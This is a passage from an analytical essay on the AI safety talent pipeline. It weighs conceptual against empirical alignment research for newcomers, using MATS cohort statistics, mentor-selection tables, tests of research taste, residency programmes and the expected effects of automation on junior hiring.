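If the two areas are equally promising, an additional researcher does 15 times as much good in conceptual work. Even someone who thinks conceptual research is only a tenth as promising should send the next researcher there.

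The result depends heavily on how many people are counted as doing conceptual work. If 12 of the 604 people in the 2025 analysis did, the weight would need to exceed only 1/49. If all 30 people in the table did, it would need to exceed about 1/19. If the number were 196, the highest total from the 2024 review, it would need to exceed roughly a half. People who disagree about what counts as conceptual can therefore reach different conclusions even if they agree about everything else.

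The formula also assumes that every entrant could do either kind of work. If all of them can do useful empirical research but only one in ten can make any progress on conceptual questions, a randomly chosen newcomer adds a tenth as much to conceptual research as the formula assumes, and the weight on conceptual research has to exceed 10/15, or two thirds. If only one in 30 can do it, conceptual research has to be twice as promising as empirical research. An individual's choice should depend on their own chance of being good at conceptual research, so somebody who has already produced a strong argument or proof shouldn't be put off by the average.

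A lack of mentors can overturn this result. Suppose the 20 conceptual researchers are all newcomers who depend on four mentors, with five places each. If a 21st person arrives and the mentors divide the same amount of help among more people, total progress may not increase. In that case, no weight, however large, would justify sending that person. But if a fifth mentor arrives with room for five capable newcomers, those five do more good in conceptual work if its weight exceeds about 1/13.5, close to the original figure. Here, conceptual research is short of mentors rather than newcomers. Empirical research can have the same problem, as employers told MATS, so the comparison depends on which area has a mentor free.

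The logarithm is also an assumption. If each agenda could use over 100 more Iterators, as yams claims, then empirical work has barely begun to see diminishing returns. Suppose the 300 empirical researchers produce the same total value as before, but each contributes an equal share, as would the next to arrive. The next one then adds ln(300)/300, or 0.019, instead of 0.0033, and conceptual research would need a weight above 0.38 to be the better choice. A conceptual agenda might also need several people before it produces much. Twenty researchers spread over ten agendas may have nobody to check their arguments, and one more person working alone on an eleventh might achieve very little.

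With equal weights, conceptual work would still come out ahead after either the one-in-ten adjustment or the change to equal shares, but not after both, which would raise the required weight to 3.8. The case for more conceptual researchers is therefore strong for people who have shown that they can do the work and who either have a mentor or don't need one, but weak for an average fellow with three months and no suitable mentor.

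### How much could career incentives explain?

Newcomers' desire to impress frontier labs cannot explain why MIRI, the largest employer in agent foundations, left the area. MIRI started to scale back its alignment research in late 2020, about a year before the MATS pilot, and later closed the team because its leaders changed their minds about what would help. Newcomers' career ambitions also don't explain why METR grew so much larger than ARC, since newcomers can't join organisations that have no money or don't want to expand.

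Experienced theorists should have been in great demand if newcomers' reluctance was the main cause of the shortage, but abramdemski lost a research job at MIRI and still had no grant more than a month later. One person's search proves little, but it fits MATS's conclusion that there were few openings. The long waiting list for theory at MATS in summer 2026 suggests that fellowships had few places too, though it postdates the period and includes people whose interests were mostly empirical.

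Career incentives could still have made the shortage worse. When an area has few jobs, newcomers have a good reason to avoid it even if it interests them. Funders then see few convincing applicants and put their money elsewhere, which leaves even fewer jobs. The critic in the 2024 exchange described such a cycle, in which young people rarely attempt independent conceptual research because nobody seems to fund it. In that case, few of them would have been waiting for such funding, but that would not show how many would apply if it existed.

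So few people did conceptual research that even a weak effect could have mattered. The MATS cohorts of summer 2023, winter 2023–24, summer 2024 and summer 2025 had about 311 fellows in total. If just one in 20 of them had decided against conceptual research because they hoped for a lab job, that would be about 16 people, nearly as many as all the agent foundations groups in the 2025 analysis had before MIRI closed its team. Nobody has measured how many fellows made that choice, and the 16 in this example would have needed mentors and, later, somebody to pay them.

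Career incentives therefore probably passed the shortage on to newcomers and deepened it, but the main causes were a lack of funding, mentors and jobs. Evidence that funded conceptual jobs stayed vacant for lack of capable applicants would suggest that incentives played a larger role. When MATS asked readers in 2024 about jobs or funding for conceptual research, much of the discussion was about whether a PhD could give people the freedom to do it. The critic knew of about a dozen professors on one list of possible supervisors, and guessed that only one or two would really welcome a student who wanted to explore.

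## What has been done to draw newcomers to less popular questions?

Between winter 2023–24 and winter 2024–25, MATS cut the share of its fellows working on interpretability from 44 to 23 per cent. Most of the freed places went to oversight, control and evals, as MATS had planned, and it is unclear whether conceptual research gained any. Some programmes that began recruiting in 2026 offer more time for slow or speculative work, or look for people trained in conceptual fields, but they are mainly for experienced researchers.

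### Advisers and a different mix of mentors

After winter 2023–24, MATS planned to set up an advisory board for choosing mentors and to reduce the share of mechanistic interpretability. Both plans were meant to change the supply of projects, not newcomers' preferences.

For winter 2024–25, MATS listed about 100 candidate advisers, invited about 30 and recruited 12, who came from safety non-profits, frontier labs, policy think tanks and grantmakers. Eighty-seven researchers applied to be mentors. Together they wanted 223 fellows, but MATS expected to take only 80. The advisers rated the prospective mentors from 1 to 10, concentrating on their own fields. As a rule of thumb, MATS accepted everyone with an average of at least 7. It also accepted some with averages between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied, and it gave special attention to specialists' ratings in neglected areas.

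These exceptions probably mattered most for unpopular agendas, because most of the panel worked on popular ones. Six of the 12 advisers worked on interpretability and six on control or red-teaming, with some overlap, but only one worked on agent foundations. All but one of the applications had at least three ratings, so applicants in agent foundations must have received most of their ratings from advisers in other areas.

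One reader complained that outsiders could not judge the panel from these totals and asked for names. MATS later named 10 of the 12. It added five advisers for summer 2025, including Caspar Oesterheld and Jesse Clifton, who study cooperation between AI systems.

This table shows the results for winter 2024–25. The "AI agency" track is the closest of the five to conceptual research because it includes agent foundations, cooperative AI, value learning and shard theory.

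| Track | Applied to mentor | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Fellows | Share of fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 | 31% |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 | 23% |
| Evals | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 | 22% |
| AI agency | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 | 13% |
| Governance | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 | 10% |

A year earlier, 17 per cent of fellows had worked on oversight or control, 18 per cent on evals and demonstrations, 8 per cent on agent foundations and 3 per cent on formal verification, according to Rocket and colleagues. Oversight and control therefore gained the most. The 13 per cent for AI agency may not be an increase on the 8 per cent for agent foundations, because the new category is broader. The earlier cohort also had mentors in cooperative AI, whose fellows the 8 per cent may not include.

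MATS did not accept nine of the 15 AI agency researchers who offered to mentor, so a lack of willing mentors was not the only limit on this work. The nine may have had weak proposals or little experience, but MATS keeps individual ratings confidential. The six it accepted averaged 1.7 fellows each, compared with 2.6 for interpretability mentors.

MATS had more trouble finding mentors in governance. It approached seven governance and strategy researchers for summer 2023, and only one was interested. For the 2024 programmes it approached 25 and asked them to tell their contacts, which brought in seven more expressions of interest. MATS thought that other fellowships were using many of the available mentors, and that its association with alignment research might put some people off. One reader replied that MATS has considerable influence over what its fellows want to study because it chooses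 both the mentors and the fellows, and pointed to ERA, where two thirds of fellows were going to work on governance or technical governance.

### A separate track for theory

MATS has a theory track, which lets it judge theorists and engineers by different standards. For theorists, it looks for mathematical maturity, independence and clear writing about abstract ideas, and cares more about whether applicants have done hard formal work than about their background. Some mentors ask for less. Richard Ngo's stream, which seeks a better account of how intelligent agents interact, has no required qualifications. Ngo looks for "very clear and curious thinking" and visits fellows about two days a week for discussions.

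The track also relaxes the deadline slightly. MATS acknowledges that theory usually takes longer than experiments and expects many fellows to keep refining their results after the programme. They still have to produce something by the end, but it can be either a conceptual write-up or a formal result. A fellow who spends ten weeks finding out why a promising definition fails could meet the requirement by writing that up, though the write-up might not impress an employer.

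Parts of the track are close to experimental work. One stream uses simplified mathematical models to explain effects seen in training, such as emergent misalignment. Another studies when AI systems can prove that their answers are correct, and its papers often combine a theorem with an experiment. Such projects may be a good compromise for newcomers, since outsiders can check part of the result fairly quickly.

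The theory track has attracted plenty of applicants whom mentors wanted. According to MATS, 33 per cent of the summer 2026 theory applicants who reached the streams got a ranking, compared with 23 per cent of empirical applicants. The two groups overlap, but so many theory applicants are on the waiting list that adding places would probably help theory more than extra advertising would.

Theorists are also cheap to support. In autumn 2026, MATS gave fellows $8,000 a month for computing on top of their stipend, and somebody working on proofs would need little of that money.

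People who want to start with an open question may still struggle to find a mentor. One newcomer to AI, who had no doctorate or technical skills, had hoped to think, write and respond to criticism until they had a thesis worth pursuing. But most MATS mentors seemed to them to want to test specific hypotheses, and they were unsure whether to apply.

### Testing research taste

If selection committees could test judgement directly, applicants would have less need to prove it with a project that is easy to evaluate. In summer 2026, many of MATS's empirical streams used a test of research taste in which applicants assessed an imaginary research direction involving nanobots. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* covers the 393 people who took it. Streams ranked 47 per cent of those who exceeded expectations on the test and 12 per cent of those who fell below them. The test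 predicted rankings about as well as MATS's main score did for the same people (AUCs of 0.63 and 0.62).

The correlation between the test and the main score was only 0.03, so the test may identify people whom the main score underrates, such as careful thinkers with average engineering skills. In summer 2026 it came too late to help many of them, because they needed a high enough main score to reach the streams. MATS has since moved its track-specific tests to the second stage, before the central review.

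This could change who does empirical research more than how many people do theory, because MATS gave the test only to empirical applicants. It is also unclear whether people with high scores do better research. The summer fellows had only just started when MATS finished its analysis, so mentors had not yet rated them.

AI could make such tests less useful. MATS flagged 24 people for misusing AI tools, and their average score was 64, the same as for applicants who exceeded expectations. Streams ranked only three of the 24.

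### Programmes for unusual research

PIBBSS has accepted people with unusual questions for several years, but it is small. It had 18 fellows in 2023, compared with 60 in MATS's summer cohort alone that year.

In August 2026, MATS invited applications for a Residency of 6 to 24 months, with up to 30 places a year. It is meant for long projects that do not fit easily into universities or companies, and MATS wants residents to be able to take risks. It has three tracks:

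- *Bridge* is for experienced people moving into AI safety from related fields. It also accepts MATS alumni who temporarily cannot join a frontier lab.
- *Anchor* is a two-year research job for people who want to develop their own agenda without doing a PhD or postdoc.
- *Incubation* is for people starting a new research agenda or organisation, and excludes those who want to extend an existing agenda.

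Incubation in effect reserves places for Connectors, whom few organisations wanted to hire in 2024. The Residency therefore offers more time and a source of paid work. But MATS expects applicants to already have a substantial body of work, though it can be unpublished. Newcomers may benefit later if residents become mentors, or if the prospect of a residency makes it less risky to start on a question that takes a long time to answer. The first residents begin in early 2027, so nobody knows yet what jobs they will get.

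Anthropic has also started recruiting from conceptual fields. Its *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* advertises a four-month fellowship, starting in January 2027, for people with a PhD or equivalent experience in philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy or law. The fellowship pays $100,000 to $167,000, while Anthropic's ordinary fellowship, at $3,850 a week, would pay about $65,000 over the same period.

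Much of the work is building evaluations and training environments for Claude, Anthropic's model. A philosopher might write difficult cases in ethics or formal epistemology. Someone trained to work on slow, open questions would therefore spend much of the four months on a legible project. The work could still help conceptual research if it leads to models that reason better about questions with no checkable answer. One stream in MATS's theory track has a similar aim, partly because its mentors expect AI to do much of the important work on alignment.

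### What employers proposed

The employers whom MATS interviewed in late 2025 suggested several changes to fellowships. Of these, a standard evaluation from each fellow's mentor would probably be the most useful to a conceptual researcher, because it could reassure employers who can't judge the project themselves.

However, because of the halo effect in mentors' ratings, a more detailed form may not produce more detailed information. MATS mentors already rate fellows on four qualities: skill in their area, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* used a statistical method to find the combination of ratings that best explains the differences between fellows. If the four ratings were unrelated and varied equally, no combination could explain more than 25 per cent of the variation. But a combination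 close to a simple average explained 60 to 69 per cent in each of four cohorts.

An employer could therefore learn from such a form whether the mentor thought highly of the fellow, but perhaps not whether the fellow had excellent ideas and mediocre coding skills, or the reverse. Conceptual researchers especially need employers to see that difference. It might help to ask mentors for examples, such as a time when the fellow rightly changed the project's direction.

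Longer observation would also suit conceptual work, because a good question may take months to produce anything an employer can see. But it would take more of senior researchers' already scarce time. A mentor with five places can supervise 20 people a year for three months each, or five people for a full year. Those five would have a better chance to show what they can do, but the mentor would have no room for the other 15.

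Four-week work trials would probably give junior researchers more reason to choose projects with quick results. In a month, a good engineer could extend an evaluation and show a team how they work, while someone trying to define corrigibility might have only a few pages of notes. A trial could suit theorists if it consisted mostly of long conversations, which is how experts prefer to identify Connectors. But employers want to find out who can work well in their own organisation, and most organisations mainly need people to run experiments.

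Interviewees also wanted fellows to practise working in large shared codebases, as they would at a lab. This should improve their job prospects, but it would leave less time for research and favour engineering projects. Another suggestion was to teach fellows more about forecasting, the economics of computing power, and which threats each research agenda addresses. That could help newcomers notice neglected questions, though it might do little to help them find jobs in those areas.

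### Will automation help junior researchers?

Most of the technical organisations expected automation to make Connectors more valuable within two years. Organisations also expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years. If they are right, running experiments quickly will help less in the job market, and newcomers will have less reason to avoid conceptual work.

AI could also make some conceptual work easier to judge. A theorist with weak programming skills could ask an AI agent to build an experiment that tests an idea, then show an employer the result. Someone at MATS has suggested that demand for Connectors might surge for this reason.

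AI had changed how labs work by late 2025. Some teams at frontier labs told MATS that their processes had completely changed in three years, and teams were moving towards using AI agents that implement entire features on their own.

Experienced people may gain most from these tools. Interviewees said that senior engineers notice and correct badly designed AI-generated code, while juniors often accept it and build something that others have to rewrite. The same may be true of research ideas. If people develop research taste by running many experiments themselves, automation could also give juniors fewer chances to develop it.

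Anthropic's Residency, which took applications until 22 November 2026, fits this pattern. Anthropic said that success in AI research increasingly depends on the ability to frame an agenda and judge what is worth doing, which is close to MATS's description of a Connector. But it sought these abilities in professors, technical founders and staff-level engineers, and didn't require a background in machine learning. In other words, Anthropic would rather teach machine learning to people who already have good judgement than wait for juniors to develop that judgement.

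Residents stay for six weeks, three months or six months and earn roughly twice as much as ordinary fellows. Each has an Anthropic mentor and works on problems that Anthropic's researchers have outlined, so residents are not completely free to choose their questions.

Anthropic still recruits junior researchers. USC Viterbi's *Apply today anthropic fellows program* (2026) told engineering students in September that they could still apply for January 2027 without a research record. The program has tracks in AI safety, security, machine-learning systems, reinforcement learning, and economics and policy. MATS also increased its intake in 2026 by adding a third annual cohort.

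Labs seem to be adding senior people for their judgement while still taking juniors for empirical work. Junior conceptual researchers have gained little from either. But fellowship places are a poor guide to permanent jobs, because a lab can take many fellows and hire few of them. Anthropic's reported hiring rate of over 35 per cent combines all past cohorts, so the rate could have fallen recently without this figure showing it. The rate for each cohort, with the previous experience of those hired, would show whether juniors are becoming less likely to be hired.

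Much may depend on how agents affect the time senior researchers have for supervision. Suppose a mentor has ten hours a week and spends two with each of five fellows. If checking the agents' work takes four of those hours, the mentor has time for only three fellows. But if agents also answer the fellows' routine questions, so that each fellow needs only one hour, the mentor can take six.
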